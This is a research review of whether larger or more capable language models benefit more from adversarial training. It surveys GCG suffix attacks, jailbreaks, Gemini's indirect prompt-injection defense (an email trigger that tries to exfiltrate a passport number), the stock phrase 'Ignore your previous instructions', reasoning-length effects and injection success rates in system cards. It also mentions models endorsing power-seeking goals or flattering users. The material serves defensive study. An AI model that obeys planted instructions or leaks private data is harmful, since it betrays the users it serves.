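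In *Solving adversarial examples requires solving exponential misalignment*, Salvatore, Fort and Ganguli (2026) studied the images that a network confidently calls cats. Natural cat photographs vary in about 20 independent ways. The images that a normally trained network accepts as cats vary in about 3,060, out of a possible 3,072. They fill nearly the whole space, so almost any picture of something else is close to one of them. Across 18 networks, those that accepted a narrower range of images were more robust, but even the most robust accepted vastly more than people would.

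Results in image recognition support the capacity argument within limits. Larger networks gain more from adversarial training when they also have more data, but each further gain takes far more resources than the last.

### Why language models may be different

The inner step is much harder with text. A pixel can become 3% brighter, but no word is 3% of the way from "send" to "delete," so an attacker has to try out whole tokens (words and word fragments), and most combinations go untested. A model trained against a weaker attack learns a weaker defense, as with Mądry and colleagues' one-step attack. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* (2026) describes spam classifiers trained only against random strings of tokens. This training did not bring the success rate of a stronger attack down to 10% at any model size.

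Text also has no obvious set *S*. For images, *S* is a small region around the original in which the correct answer is supposed to stay the same. In text, changing one word can reverse the meaning of a request, while a jailbreak may wrap the same request in three pages of fiction. A region small enough to preserve meaning would leave out most real attacks. That may be why, in Ehghaghi and colleagues' tests, model size helped against an automated search, the attack most like those on images, but hardly at all against templates.

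The law of robustness concerns models that have memorized some of the noise in their training data, so it may not apply to most of what a language model learns. Bartoldson and colleagues report that one of Meta's Llama models has 6.7 billion parameters and was trained on a trillion tokens of text, or about 150 tokens per parameter. A model like that can't have memorized much of the noise in its text, so the law doesn't require it to be larger in order to be smooth. The law could still matter for the much smaller set of examples used in defensive training, which a model can memorize.

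Finally, a larger language model has more kinds of attack to resist. A CIFAR-10 classifier chooses among ten labels however large it is, so extra parameters can go toward drawing a better boundary. A larger language model can also read more languages, decode ciphers and operate more tools. For example, a model needs to learn to refuse harmful requests written in a cipher only if it can read the cipher. Capacity and the number of attacks to resist both grow with model size, and the capacity argument doesn't show which grows faster.

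### Understanding the lesson

A more capable model might also gain more because it infers what the training examples are meant to teach. Suppose a developer trains an email assistant on 100 messages that contain planted instructions, many of which begin "Ignore your previous instructions." A weak model may learn to distrust that phrase, while a more capable one may learn that people who write to the user have no authority to give the assistant orders, a lesson that also applies to planted instructions worded differently. The more capable model would then need fewer examples to reach the same robustness.

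The two kinds of model respond differently to data, which hints that understanding helps. The image networks started from scratch, and the larger ones needed more training images to show their advantage. Howe and colleagues started from language models that had already learned from a great deal of text, and the larger ones needed fewer rounds of adversarial training. Capacity alone doesn't obviously predict that, but a model that already understands the examples would learn faster from them. However, larger models may learn any new task from fewer examples, whether or not the task has a purpose to understand.

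Comparing models with the same number of parameters but different ability is the clearest way to separate the two explanations. The Pythia models suit this because their developers released copies saved at many points during training. If later copies need fewer attack examples than earlier ones to become equally robust, extra parameters can't be the reason. If the copies learn equally fast and only models with more parameters do better, capacity is the more likely explanation.

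As another test, researchers could train models of several sizes to refuse any request that contains one of a few hundred random strings, a rule with no purpose to understand. If larger models have as big an advantage on this rule as on real attacks, understanding the purpose of the examples adds little to that advantage.

Another useful check is whether a small model fails on the attacks it trained on. Mądry and colleagues' smallest networks did, as one would expect if they lacked capacity. If a small language model resists every attack in its training set but fails when someone rewords them, it had enough capacity to fit the examples but learned the wrong rule from them.

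## Do larger language models gain more from adversarial training?

The AI company Anthropic reported an early case of safety training that worked better on larger language models. In *Red Teaming Language Models to Reduce Harms*, Ganguli, Lovitt and colleagues (2022) paid 324 US crowdworkers to try to make an AI assistant behave badly in conversation, an exercise known as red teaming. The assistant ran on models with 2.7, 13 or 52 billion parameters, and the crowdworkers made 38,961 attempts without knowing which model they were attacking.

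Each size came in four versions. The plain version had one sample conversation to imitate, and the prompted version had 14, in which the assistant was helpful, honest and harmless. The rejection-sampling version wrote 16 answers and showed the crowdworker the two that a separate scoring model rated least harmful. The fourth version was trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) to write answers that the scoring model rated highly. The scoring model learned to judge harm from attacks in which crowdworkers picked the more harmful of two answers. RLHF was therefore a kind of training against attacks, though looser than adversarial training.

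By the scoring model's ratings, larger RLHF models were harder to attack than smaller ones, while the other three versions, including the plain models, showed no trend with size. On this measure, larger models therefore gained more from RLHF training.

That measure favors RLHF models because RLHF trains a model to score well on it. The crowdworkers also rated their own success from 0 to 4, and those ratings showed no clear trend with model size. But people often disagreed about what counts as success. When three other people reviewed 1,000 of the conversations, agreement on how well the attacks had worked was 0.32, on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect.

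Ganguli and colleagues also matched the scoring model's size to the assistant's, so the largest assistant may have gained more because its scoring model was better. The rejection-sampling versions used the same scoring models and didn't improve with size, which is weak evidence against this explanation. But these versions were the hardest to attack even at the smallest size, partly because they tended to give evasive answers, so they had less room to improve.

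RLHF may also have reduced usefulness less in the larger models. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* cites another Anthropic experiment, in which RLHF lowered scores on standard tests for models below about 10 billion parameters and raised them for models of 13 and 52 billion.

### Howe and colleagues' experiments

A better test would give the same defensive training to models that differ only in size. Howe and colleagues, most of them at the research organization FAR.AI, came close to this with Pythia models of 7.6 million to 11.6 billion parameters, and later added Alibaba's Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 billion parameters upward. They replaced the part of each model that predicts the next token with one that chooses between two labels, then trained the model on up to 20,000 examples of a task.

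Six tasks were of this kind: telling spam from genuine email, judging whether a film review is positive, choosing the more helpful of two AI answers, choosing the more harmless of two AI answers, checking whether a typed password matches a stored one, and comparing the lengths of two words. In a seventh task, the Qwen2.5 models wrote free-form answers to harmful requests, such as one for help planning a home invasion.

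The attacks added a short string of tokens, usually ten, to the text. One attacked email was an ordinary notice about a failed download that ended with words including "debtors rheumatoid stick wretched." A person can see that the extra words don't change what the email is, so a model that changes its label has made a mistake.

The simplest attack picked tokens at random until the model failed or the budget ran out. The main attack, greedy coordinate gradient (GCG), needs access to the model's internals. At each step, it calculates which changes to the string are most likely to push the model toward the wrong label, tries 128 of them, and keeps the best. Running GCG for more steps makes the attack stronger.

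Each of the adversarial training rounds described earlier used 200 newly attacked examples and 1,000 training examples. From the fourth round on, 800 of the 1,000 were attacked examples. The sampling favored those that were recent or still difficult for the model.

The training attacks grew stronger, from about 8 steps at the start to 64 at the end, because a model that already resists weak attacks learns little from more of them. Smaller models trained for more rounds (60 for the smallest and 5 for the largest) to make total computation more equal across sizes.

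Nearly all the computation went into finding attacks. By a rough count from these settings, attacking 200 examples with 64 steps each takes as much computation as running the model 1.7 million times, while training on 1,000 examples takes as much as running it about 3,000 times.

### Results before and after training

Before adversarial training, larger models were not reliably harder to attack. On the film review task, a GCG attack of fixed strength fooled the smallest model almost every time and the largest less than 20% of the time. On the spam task, the attack succeeded more often against a model with 6.7 billion parameters than against one with 124 million. Size made no difference on the word length task.

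Chance explains some of this unevenness. In *Does Robustness Improve with Scale?*, a blog post on the early results, Howe, Zając and colleagues (2024) compared copies of the same models saved during the last 3% of pretraining. Some copies were much easier to attack than others, and these differences could outweigh the effect of doubling model size, or sometimes even of increasing it tenfold.

Adversarial training helped models of every size. Howe and colleagues found that attack success fell from above 90% to below 20% within five rounds on several tasks. An earlier preprint, *Effects of Scale on Language Model Robustness* (Howe, McKenzie and colleagues, 2024), gives more detail on the spam task. Before adversarial training, a 12-step GCG attack succeeded more than half the time against all but one of the models, and more than 75% of the time against the three smallest. After five rounds,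 it succeeded less than 10% of the time against every model, and 1% or less against the three largest. The models kept their accuracy on ordinary examples.

Adversarial training also took much less computation than building a bigger model. On film reviews, a roughly 30-fold increase in pretraining computation cut the success of a fixed attack from 99% to 15%. Adversarial training that used less than 2% as much computation as pretraining cut attack success from 95% to 2%.

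### How the claim changed

Over a year, Howe, Zając and colleagues changed their account of how size affects adversarial training. The strongest version is in their 2024 workshop abstract, *Exploring Scaling Trends in LLM Robustness*, where they wrote that larger models "respond substantially more effectively to adversarial training" and that size brings little or no benefit without a defense.

In the blog post's experiments, researchers trained Pythia models with 7 million to 1 billion parameters against a 10-step GCG attack for the same number of rounds, and the larger models learned faster. When they extended the training to 30 rounds, the larger models also seemed to level off at lower attack success rates. But the researchers warned that each round takes proportionally more compute for a larger model, and that smaller models would need many more rounds before anyone could conclude that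 they can't catch up.

In the preprint, the researchers emphasized different results. They described adversarial training as narrowing the robustness gap between small and large models. When they compared models by the share of pretraining computation spent on adversarial training, larger models were more robust throughout, but all sizes improved at similar rates.

Howe and colleagues published the final version at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2025. In the abstract, they report that increasing model size improves sample efficiency but worsens compute efficiency. In the results, they say that large and small models benefit proportionally, and that the large ones keep their lead but do not extend it. In the conclusion, however, they say that adversarial training is more effective on larger models.

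These statements are compatible, because they rest on different measures of what training costs and what it achieves.

### Rounds, computation and pretraining

In *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, Jeremy Canale reanalyzed the public data from these experiments using a preregistered method. He calculated what it took to bring the success rate of a 128-step GCG attack on spam classifiers down to 10%, for eight sizes of Pythia model with two training runs at each size. The table applies his fitted trends to the smallest and largest models.

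| Cost of reaching 10% attack success | 7.6 million parameters | 2.6 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Training examples, relative to the smallest model | 1 | about 1/12 |
| Total computation, relative to the smallest model | 1 | about 33 |
| Share of pretraining computation | 0.3% | 0.03% |

The larger model is about 340 times the size of the smaller one. It needs far fewer examples for adversarial training, but each takes so much more computation to process that the total is still 33 times as high. As a fraction of the computation used for pretraining, however, adversarial training takes only a tenth as much for the larger model.

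The best way to compare models depends on whether examples or computation is scarce. If people have to discover the attacks by hand, examples are scarce, and the blog post describes the larger models' advantage in that situation as profound. If an algorithm generates the attacks, computation is the main constraint, and a small model takes less of it to harden. But a developer who needs a large model for other reasons can't harden a small one instead, so the more useful number for that developer is the computation used for adversarial training as a share of pretraining computation.

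Comparing models by number of training rounds probably overstates the larger models' advantage in the later experiments. Smaller models trained for more rounds, so the attacks they trained on became stronger more slowly. By the fifth round, the smallest model was training on attacks of about 13 steps and the largest on attacks of 64 steps. Pythia models of every size read the same 300 billion tokens during pretraining, so identical adversarial training would use the same share of each model's pretraining computation. Under this schedule, the first five rounds used a share three to four times as large for the largest model as for the smallest. The experiments in the blog post used one attack strength for all sizes, and the larger models still learned faster, so at least part of their advantage is real.

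The amount of training a model needs to reach a fixed target also depends on where it starts. A larger model that starts ahead of a smaller one will reach 10% with less training, even if both improve at the same rate.

Which model gains more depends on how the gain is measured, as in the hypothetical table near the start. Suppose five rounds of training cut attack success from 90% to 9% on a small spam classifier and from 55% to 1% on a large one, figures that fit the ranges in the preprint. The small model's rate fell by 81 percentage points and the large one's by 54, so the gap between them shrank from 35 points to 8. As a ratio, the small model's rate fell tenfold and the large one's 55-fold. In log-odds, the gains were 4.5 and 4.8, almost the same. Researchers could correctly report from these results that training narrowed the gap, that both models benefited about equally, or that the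 larger one benefited much more.

As in the Pythia family, larger Qwen2.5 models needed fewer rounds but more computation, and all sizes improved at similar rates. The differences between sizes were smaller than in Pythia. Alibaba hasn't published how much text it used to pretrain each model, so the shares of pretraining computation for Qwen2.5 are based on the researchers' estimates.

### Small classifiers and one kind of defense

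All of these adversarial training results come from classifiers with two possible answers. That makes success easy to judge, but a model that writes text can fail in many more ways. The Pythia runs that Canale analyzed also stop at 2.6 billion parameters, which is tiny by current standards. And the training examples were nearly all short strings of gibberish at the end of a text, so a model might learn little more than to ignore an odd ending. (Howe and colleagues also tried moving the string, among other changes to the attack.)

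The changing training schedule also makes the trend with size uncertain. *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws* reports that total computation on the spam task grows as model size to the power 0.60, with a 95% confidence interval of 0.42 to 0.78. An exponent below 1 means that larger models needed fewer examples than smaller ones. The exponent is also below 1 on the film review, password and word length tasks, although the estimate for word length is less certain. Canale thinks the slower schedule probably inflated the small models' computation, which would make the true exponent higher. The estimate for the four smallest models alone, which all had the same schedule, is 0.25, but the interval runs from −0.37 to 0.87.

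Weak evidence also suggested that the resources needed to make a model robust rise faster at larger sizes (p = 0.06). If so, a trend fitted to small models will underestimate the resources that large ones need.

The results do not support the strongest version of the capacity argument. All 16 spam classifiers, including those with 7.6 million parameters, reached the 10% target and resisted fresh attacks on emails outside their training set, so they had enough capacity for this defense. By contrast, Mądry and colleagues' smallest image networks learned nothing useful from strong adversarial training. The larger classifiers had a better starting point and learned faster per example.

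### Models that write answers

More recent studies have applied one kind of defensive training to several language models. *Consistency Training Helps Stop Sycophancy and Jailbreaks* (2025) covers Google's open Gemma 2 models with 2 and 27 billion parameters. One method trained the models on pairs of answers, one better than the other. Another trained a model's internal activity on a jailbreak to match its activity on the same request without the jailbreak. The researchers measured how often attacks succeeded on two sets of harmful requests, ClearHarm and WildguardTest.

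*Meta-SecAlign* (2025) applies the same recipe for resisting prompt injection to models including Alibaba's Qwen3-4B and Qwen3.6-27B. The researchers tested it on benchmarks including AgentDojo, which involves carrying out tasks with tools, and SEP.

| Training and test | Smaller model, before and after | Larger model, before and after | Change in log-odds, smaller and larger |
|---|---|---|---|
| Answer pairs, ClearHarm (Gemma 2) | 54.4% → 2.2% | 71.3% → 1.8% | 3.97, 4.91 |
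| Answer pairs, WildguardTest (Gemma 2) | 39.2% → 21.3% | 44.4% → 13.3% | 0.87, 1.65 |
| Matched activity, ClearHarm (Gemma 2) | 54.4% → 16.9% | 71.3% → 13.5% | 1.77, 2.77 |
| Matched activity, WildguardTest (Gemma 2) | 39.2% → 21.9% | 44.4% → 24.6% | 0.83, 0.90 |
| Injection defense, SEP (Qwen) | 97.3% → 5.8% | 98.9% → 6.4% | 6.37, 7.18 |
| Injection defense, AgentDojo (Qwen) | 3.4% → 0.7% | 26.7% → 2.2% | 1.61, 2.78 |

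The larger model gained more in every row, in both percentage points and log-odds. But it was also more vulnerable before training in every row, and ended up more robust in only three of the six. In these tests, training mostly removed a disadvantage the larger models had started with.

The first two rows are the best evidence of a real extra gain, because the larger Gemma model overtook the smaller one. It doesn't seem to have done this by refusing more requests of every kind. After training on answer pairs, it answered 73.3% of harmless requests that look harmful, compared with 74.4% before. The smaller model's rate fell from 69.8% to 64.0%, but the margins of error are about nine points, so the two models may not differ on this measure.

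The AgentDojo row probably exaggerates the difference. Before training, Qwen3-4B completed only 43% of its users' tasks, while Qwen3.6-27B completed 90%. An agent that often fails at its user's tasks will often fail at an attacker's too, even when it attempts them. The small model's low attack success rate before training may therefore reflect incompetence rather than robustness, and it left little for training to improve. The two Qwen models also belong to different generations, so they differ in more than size.

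Other models in the same studies don't fit the pattern. Meta's Llama 4 Scout, which is larger than either Qwen model, went from 96.2% to 5.4% on SEP and from 4.9% to 1.2% on AgentDojo. In log-odds, it gained slightly less than the smallest model on both benchmarks. For Gemini 2.5 Flash, which is more capable than either Gemma model, matching internal activity lowered attack success on ClearHarm only from 67.8% to 52.2%. On WildguardTest, though, Gemini gained slightly more than the Gemma models.

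Adversarially training larger models could take much less computation if they can learn from attacks on smaller ones. *SecPO* (2026) generated strong prompt injections against the 8-billion-parameter Llama 3.1, saved them, and used them to train Qwen3.6-27B. It reports that this gave better security against adaptive attacks than Meta-SecAlign did. The larger model's average score on six tests of usefulness was 88.9% before training and 89.1% after. With Howe and colleagues' settings, finding the attacks takes 70 to 560 times as much computation as training on them. Skipping that search for the large model would remove most of the extra computation it needs compared with a small one, provided the borrowed attacks taught it as much as its own would.

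### Mixed evidence from other tasks

*On the Scaling of Robustness and Effectiveness in Dense Retrieval* (2025) examines models that search engines use to match queries with documents. A simple, smooth formula relating robustness to model size fit the data well only after adversarial training, which improved robustness at every size. Howe and colleagues saw a similar change in their first experiments, where the trend with size was noisy before adversarial training and much more consistent afterward. One explanation is that a model's robustness is largely accidental until adversarial training teaches it to be robust, and learning tends to improve steadily with size.

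Among guard models, which are classifiers that developers train to screen requests for harmful content, the larger version can instead be less accurate. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (2025) found that the 2-billion-parameter version of Google's ShieldGemma classified 62.4% of prompts correctly, and the 9-billion version 54.7%. Meta's LlamaGuard 3 scored 59.9% with 1 billion parameters and 48.4% with 8 billion. These are finished products, so the larger versions may have started out worse or been trained differently. But the results are a reason not to assume that a larger model will be more robust just because its developer trained it for safety.

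Canale's second experiment, reported in *Toward Alignment Scaling Laws*, used much larger models than the spam classifiers. He gave Qwen2.5 models from 0.5 to 72 billion parameters the same corrective training, which adjusted a small add-on to each model and left the original parameters unchanged. He then counted how many examples each model needed to reach a fixed target on three problems: choosing false answers to factual questions, endorsing risky goals such as seeking power, and agreeing with whatever view a user had just stated.

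Each doubling of model size cut the number of examples needed by about half for false answers, 30% for risky goals and 7% for agreeing with the user. The reduction for the spam classifiers was 25%. Agreeing with the user is the closest of the three problems to robustness, since someone is pushing the model toward a particular answer. The estimated benefit of size was smallest for this problem, and too uncertain to show whether size helped at all.

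Part of the larger models' advantage on false answers came from choosing fewer of them to begin with, so they needed less improvement to reach the target. When Canale set the target relative to each model's starting error rate, the advantage shrank considerably. For both false answers and risky goals, the number of examples needed fell more slowly as the models grew, and it had nearly stopped falling among the largest models.

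## Does the pattern hold in frontier models?

Most of the models in these experiments were small, and many only had to choose between two labels. The leading commercial models are far more capable, and they read email, browse the web and act for their users. Their developers train them to resist attacks but seldom publish comparisons of the models before and after that training.

### How Google hardened Gemini

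*Lessons from Defending Gemini Against Indirect Prompt Injections* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2025) describes how Google DeepMind trained Gemini 2.5 to ignore instructions planted in the material it reads. In a typical test, a user asks Gemini to summarize her email. One message comes from an attacker and contains a passage, called a trigger, meant to make Gemini send him her passport number. The attack succeeds only if Gemini issues the command that sends the correct number. The attacker doesn't know the number or what else the user has said, so he needs a trigger that works in many different conversations.

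To build the training data, the researchers generated a large and varied set of conversations in which Gemini used tools such as email and had access to private information. They then ran automated attacks to find triggers that worked, used those to generate many thousands more, and inserted them into the conversations.

Finally, to get a correct response to each successful attack, they followed the planted text with a warning against revealing private information and kept the responses in which the attack failed. A filter discarded any response that did more or less than the user had asked. This method kept the correct responses close to what Gemini would normally write, which reduced the risk that training on them would make the model worse at other things.

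The researchers then attacked the trained model with three methods that query the target repeatedly to find a good trigger. TAP and Actor Critic write triggers in ordinary language, while Beam Search adds strings of random-looking tokens. The table compares the results with those for Gemini 2.0, which had no such defense. The training data included the email tool but not the calendar tool.

| Scenario and attack | Gemini 2.0 | Gemini 2.5, with training |
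|---|---|---|
| Email, TAP | 99.8% | 53.6% |
| Email, Actor Critic | 66.2% | 40.8% |
| Email, Beam Search | 74.8% | 4.2% |
| Calendar, TAP | 100% | 94.6% |
| Calendar, Actor Critic | 96.8% | 59.6% |
| Calendar, Beam Search | 98.6% | 0% |

Shi and colleagues report that the average attack success rate fell by about 47 percentage points, from 89% to 42%. Most of the drop came from Beam Search, which fell from 87% to 2%. The average for the two attacks in ordinary language fell only from 91% to 62%. Attackers also did not consistently have to work harder. TAP needed 2,160 queries to find its best trigger in each scenario, fewer than against Gemini 2.0.

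The training looked much more effective on a fixed set of 1,799 prompts, whose triggers the researchers had optimized against Gemini 2.0. Attack success on this set fell from 92% to 18%, even though the prompts used five tools that were not in the training data. Shi and colleagues say they would have overestimated Gemini 2.5's robustness without the fresh attacks.

They also suggest that Gemini 2.5's greater capability probably kept the success rate of ordinary-language attacks from falling further. A model that follows instructions better may also follow an attacker's instructions better, and they found that such models were sometimes easier to attack.

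If so, Gemini 2.5 may have been more vulnerable than Gemini 2.0 before its robustness training, in which case the training achieved more than the table shows. For example, if Actor Critic would have succeeded 90% of the time in the email scenario against Gemini 2.5 without robustness training, the training removed 49 percentage points instead of 25. But TAP already succeeded almost every time against Gemini 2.0. Either a further rise in vulnerability couldn't show up in those near-perfect scores, or the training worked less well on the more capable model, which would be a negative interaction.

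Testing attacks on Gemini 2.5 without the training and on Gemini 2.0 with it could have distinguished these explanations. Shi and colleagues report neither test, so their results don't show whether capability raised or lowered the payoff from training.

The warning that helped produce the training data was also a strong defense. In the calendar scenario, it cut TAP's success rate against Gemini 2.0 from 100% to 10.8%. Gemini 2.5 was trained on examples of the behavior the warning produces, but TAP succeeded against it 94.6% of the time without the warning and 6.2% with it. The warning's drawback is that it forbids the model to reveal private information even when the user wants to share it.

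### Letting the model think for longer

A reasoning model writes out intermediate steps before it answers, and it usually does better on hard problems when it can write more of them. Longer reasoning raises capability without retraining the model, so researchers can vary capability and robustness training separately.

In *Trading Inference-Time Compute for Adversarial Robustness*, Zaremba, Nitishinskaya and colleagues (2025) tested two of OpenAI's early reasoning models, o1-preview and o1-mini. In one group of tasks, the model had to solve a math problem and ignore everything between two markers. The attacker could write anything there and tried to make the model answer "42" or the correct answer plus one. The longer the models reasoned, the less often attacks succeeded, and in many tests the success rate fell toward zero. OpenAI had not adversarially trained the models for these tasks.

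Longer reasoning didn't always help. In some tests, attacks succeeded more often at first as reasoning increased, because a model needs some reasoning to carry out the attacker's instructions. When seeking harmful information, attackers found ways to word requests so that answering didn't clearly break the rules, and more reasoning did not reliably stop them. Zaremba and colleagues compare the model to a judge, who can apply a clear law more reliably with more time to think but can't fix a vague one.

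Wu, Xiang and colleagues (2025), in *Does More Inference-Time Compute Really Help Robustness?*, found a similar benefit in 12 open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. They cut the reasoning off at a set length, or added the word "Wait" to make the model continue. When they raised the limit from 100 to 16,000 tokens, Alibaba's QwQ-32B went from ignoring about 35% of planted instructions to about 75%, and from resisting about 60% of attempts to extract a secret to about 80%. But the prompts told the models to ignore other instructions, so the extra reasoning mostly helped them follow a rule they already had. Refusals of plainly harmful requests hardly changed.

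These results count only failures in the final answer. When Wu and colleagues also counted failures in the reasoning, longer reasoning made the models less robust. One 14-billion-parameter model kept planted instructions out of its reasoning about 90% of the time with 100 reasoning tokens, but less than 20% with 16,000.

Their explanation is that every extra token is another chance to write something the attacker wants. If each token has an independent risk *p*, the chance of at least one failure in *L* tokens is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*L*. With a risk of one in 10,000 per token, that is 1% for 100 tokens and 80% for 16,000. How much this matters depends on the attack. A password in visible reasoning has already leaked, but a planted instruction that the model mentions and then rejects may do no harm, unless the model can use tools while it reasons.

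### Does training make reasoning more useful?

McDonald, Lei and colleagues propose in *Get Rich or Die Scaling* (2025) that extra reasoning helps most when a model is already fairly robust. They started from one of Zaremba and colleagues' weaker results, in which the longest reasoning lowered attack success against a version of o1 only from 46% to 39% on images altered to mislead a different model.

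Their hypothesis is that a model can reason past an attack only if it can still interpret the image. If altered pixels make a beetle look like something else, more reasoning about the wrong object doesn't help. Adversarial training exposes the model to altered images, which should enable it to interpret them and follow its instructions.

The researchers tested this on models that answer questions about pictures and had received different amounts of adversarial training. Each picture contained text telling the model to be rude, and an attacker also altered the pixels to make the rude reply more likely. They then added an instruction to ignore any text in the picture. They measured robustness by the attacker's loss, which is higher when the model is less likely to give the rude reply.

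| Model | Adversarial training | Loss without the instruction | Loss with the instruction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-v1.5 | None | 2.0 | Attack succeeded |
| FARE-LLaVA-v1.5 | Some | 7.0 | 7.2 |
| Delta2-LLaVA-v1.5 | Extensive | 12.4 | 21.1 |

The instruction had no effect on the untrained model, made almost no difference to the moderately trained one, and helped the extensively trained one a great deal. Equivalently, adversarial training helped more when the model had an instruction to apply. But the three models differ in more than the amount of training.

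Another of their experiments is closer to a controlled comparison. A reasoning model with 20 billion parameters gained little from longer reasoning on altered images. The researchers then adversarially trained only the part that processes images, and longer reasoning helped much more. For example, given a picture of a weevil, the adversarially trained model identified the insect correctly, and its reasoning included 28 mentions of the distinctive snout. The original model's reasoning included four mentions of a snout but concluded there wasn't one, and its answer was wrong.

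This is some of the best evidence that capability and robustness training reinforce each other, because the two versions differ only in their training. But the capability here is extra thinking time rather than size or general knowledge, and the attacks worked by altering images. Zaremba and colleagues saw large gains in robustness on text without adversarial training for the tasks. McDonald and colleagues can explain this by arguing that ordinary training already includes the words and sentences that make up most text attacks. That is plausible, but it makes the hypothesis harder to test on language models, because nobody can precisely measure how closely an attack resembles a model's training data.

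### A superhuman Go program

Game programs also think before they act, by searching through possible sequences of moves. KataGo, an open-source program for the board game Go, plays far better than any human. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes how researchers trained another program solely to beat it. Their program won by exploiting KataGo's poor judgment of groups of stones that form a ring. The attack could work even when KataGo searched up to 10 million steps before each move, and one of the researchers learned to use it to beat several superhuman programs without a computer's help.

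KataGo's developers responded with a form of adversarial training. From December 2022, 0.08% of KataGo's self-play games began from positions based on the attack. The share later grew to a few tenths of a percent as players found more such positions.

*Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?* (2024) reports that newly trained attackers still beat the strongest KataGo networks from December 2023 and May 2024. One attacker won 91% of its games against the December network with a new trick that got KataGo to repeatedly give away two stones for nothing. Human experts can copy these attacks.

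The December network searched only 512 steps per move in those games, and the new attack worked less well when the network searched more. More search helped much less against the original ring attack. As with language models, extra thinking seems to correct some errors but not those caused by a basic misjudgment of the position.

KataGo shows that a program can be much better than people at a task, train against a known attack, and still lose to a new one. It is weaker evidence about whether capability raises the payoff from training, because nobody gave a weaker Go program the same training. Heavier training might also have worked better, since less than 1% of KataGo's practice games came from the attack positions.

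### The same training at different sizes

In *Dual-Adversarial Safety Alignment*, Shen, Fu and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to several sizes of Qwen3. They used 1,000 jailbreaks that had fooled a stronger model. That model explained what each request was hiding, how the disguise worked and how to recognize it, and then wrote a refusal. The smaller models trained on these explanations.

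The table averages attack success over four benchmarks and the change in usefulness over four tests of mathematics, science and general knowledge. It leaves out a fifth test, a competition with only 30 problems, where one answer changes the score by 3.3 points.

| Qwen3 model | Attack success before | Attack success after | Change in usefulness scores, points |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 billion parameters | 64% | 10% | −7.6 |
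| 1.7 billion | 43% | 7% | −3.0 |
| 4 billion | 26% | 4% | −0.5 |
| 8 billion | 23% | 3% | −1.8 |

The gain in robustness did not clearly grow with model size. Attack success fell six- or sevenfold in every model, and in log-odds the smallest model gained slightly more than the largest (2.7 against 2.2). But the two smallest models lost more usefulness, and the smallest lost about 15% of its original score. If the payoff is robustness minus lost usefulness, the larger models did better, mainly because training reduced their usefulness less.

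This fits the idea that a small network has less room for a new skill and must give up more of its old ones. However, the pattern doesn't appear in four other models that Shen and colleagues trained. The company DeepSeek had made these by teaching smaller models to imitate its own. The smallest, with 1.5 billion parameters, improved most on the same four usefulness tests. After training, the largest, with 14 billion, had an average attack success rate of 21%, compared with 7% for a model half its size.

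Shen and colleagues suggest that differences in style explain part of the gap. A DeepSeek model wrote the explanations, so DeepSeek's smaller models already reasoned in much the same way, while the Qwen3 models had to adapt, which may be harder for small models. If so, the loss in the table comes partly from a mismatch between teacher and student that a developer could avoid.

The smaller versions of the guard models ShieldGemma and LlamaGuard 3 had higher overall accuracy than the larger ones, but this mostly reflects response bias. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* reports accuracy on harmful and harmless prompts separately, which is enough to calculate sensitivity and the response criterion.

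| Guard model | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged | Sensitivity, *d′* | Response criterion, *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ShieldGemma, 2 billion parameters | 45% | 6% | 1.45 | 0.85 |
| ShieldGemma, 9 billion | 32% | 4% | 1.28 | 1.10 |
| LlamaGuard 3, 1 billion | 58% | 36% | 0.55 | 0.08 |
| LlamaGuard 3, 8 billion | 22% | 3% | 1.15 | 1.35 |

The larger LlamaGuard is twice as good at telling harmful prompts from harmless ones. It scored lower than the smaller version because it flags very few prompts, and 935 of the 1,445 test prompts were harmful. The smaller one would be a poor choice for a service with mostly ordinary users, since it would block more than a third of their harmless requests.

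The smaller version of ShieldGemma has slightly higher sensitivity than the larger one, but the difference is within the margin of error. It was also about eight points more accurate, but its accuracy varied by much more than that, from 49% to 69%, depending on the wording of the instructions around each prompt. The study suggests that larger guard models may overfit, or memorize their training examples rather than learn what makes a request harmful. But a higher threshold for flagging can explain the LlamaGuard results alone.

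### The 2026 model reports

Developers publish a report, often called a system card, with each major model. Anthropic's reports give the most detail on prompt injection. The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* reports that strong attacks on an earlier model, Opus 4.5, succeeded 4.7% of the time with one attempt, 33.6% with ten and 63% with 100. Google's Gemini 3 Pro and OpenAI's GPT-5.1 did worse, with attack success rates as high as 92%. VentureBeat noted in early 2026 that OpenAI's own report had no equivalent figures for repeated attacks.

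In July 2026, Anthropic released Claude Opus 5 with results from two kinds of test. One was an outside benchmark of planted instructions, for which Schneier quotes the success rates with 15 attempts. The other tested attacks on a model operating a web browser, without the protective software that Anthropic adds to its products. The Anthropic model classes in the table, from least to most capable, are Sonnet, Opus and Mythos.

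| Model | Planted instructions, 15 attempts | Browser, no extended thinking | Browser, extended thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | 5.9% | 1.01% | 0.93% |
| Opus 4.8 | 5.5% | 17.8% | 31.5% |
| Opus 5 | 2.0% | 4.30% | 3.70% |
| Mythos 5 | 2.6% | not given | 29.7% |

On the outside benchmark, the two more capable models of the new generation did better than Sonnet 5, as expected if capability helps. On the browser attacks, Sonnet 5 did best by a wide margin, and attacks on Mythos 5 succeeded about 32 times as often. Because the same models, all trained by one company, rank differently on the two tests, a correlation between capability and robustness from either test alone would be misleading.

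The last two columns differ in the direction McDonald and colleagues' hypothesis predicts. Thinking nearly doubled attack success against Opus 4.8, the least robust of the three models with both figures, and slightly lowered it against the other two. But the improvements for Opus 5 and Sonnet 5 are small enough to be chance, and the hypothesis predicts little or no gain for a weak model, not a large loss. A simple explanation for the loss is that Opus 4.8 used the extra thinking to carry out the attacker's instructions more competently, as Zaremba and colleagues saw at low levels of reasoning.

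OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol did about as well on the outside benchmark as its less capable predecessor, GPT-5.5 (20.0% against 20.8%). Muse Spark, at 16.5%, was the best model from a company other than Anthropic. Anthropic published these comparisons to promote its own product, so independent results would be more convincing, although the benchmark came from outside the company.

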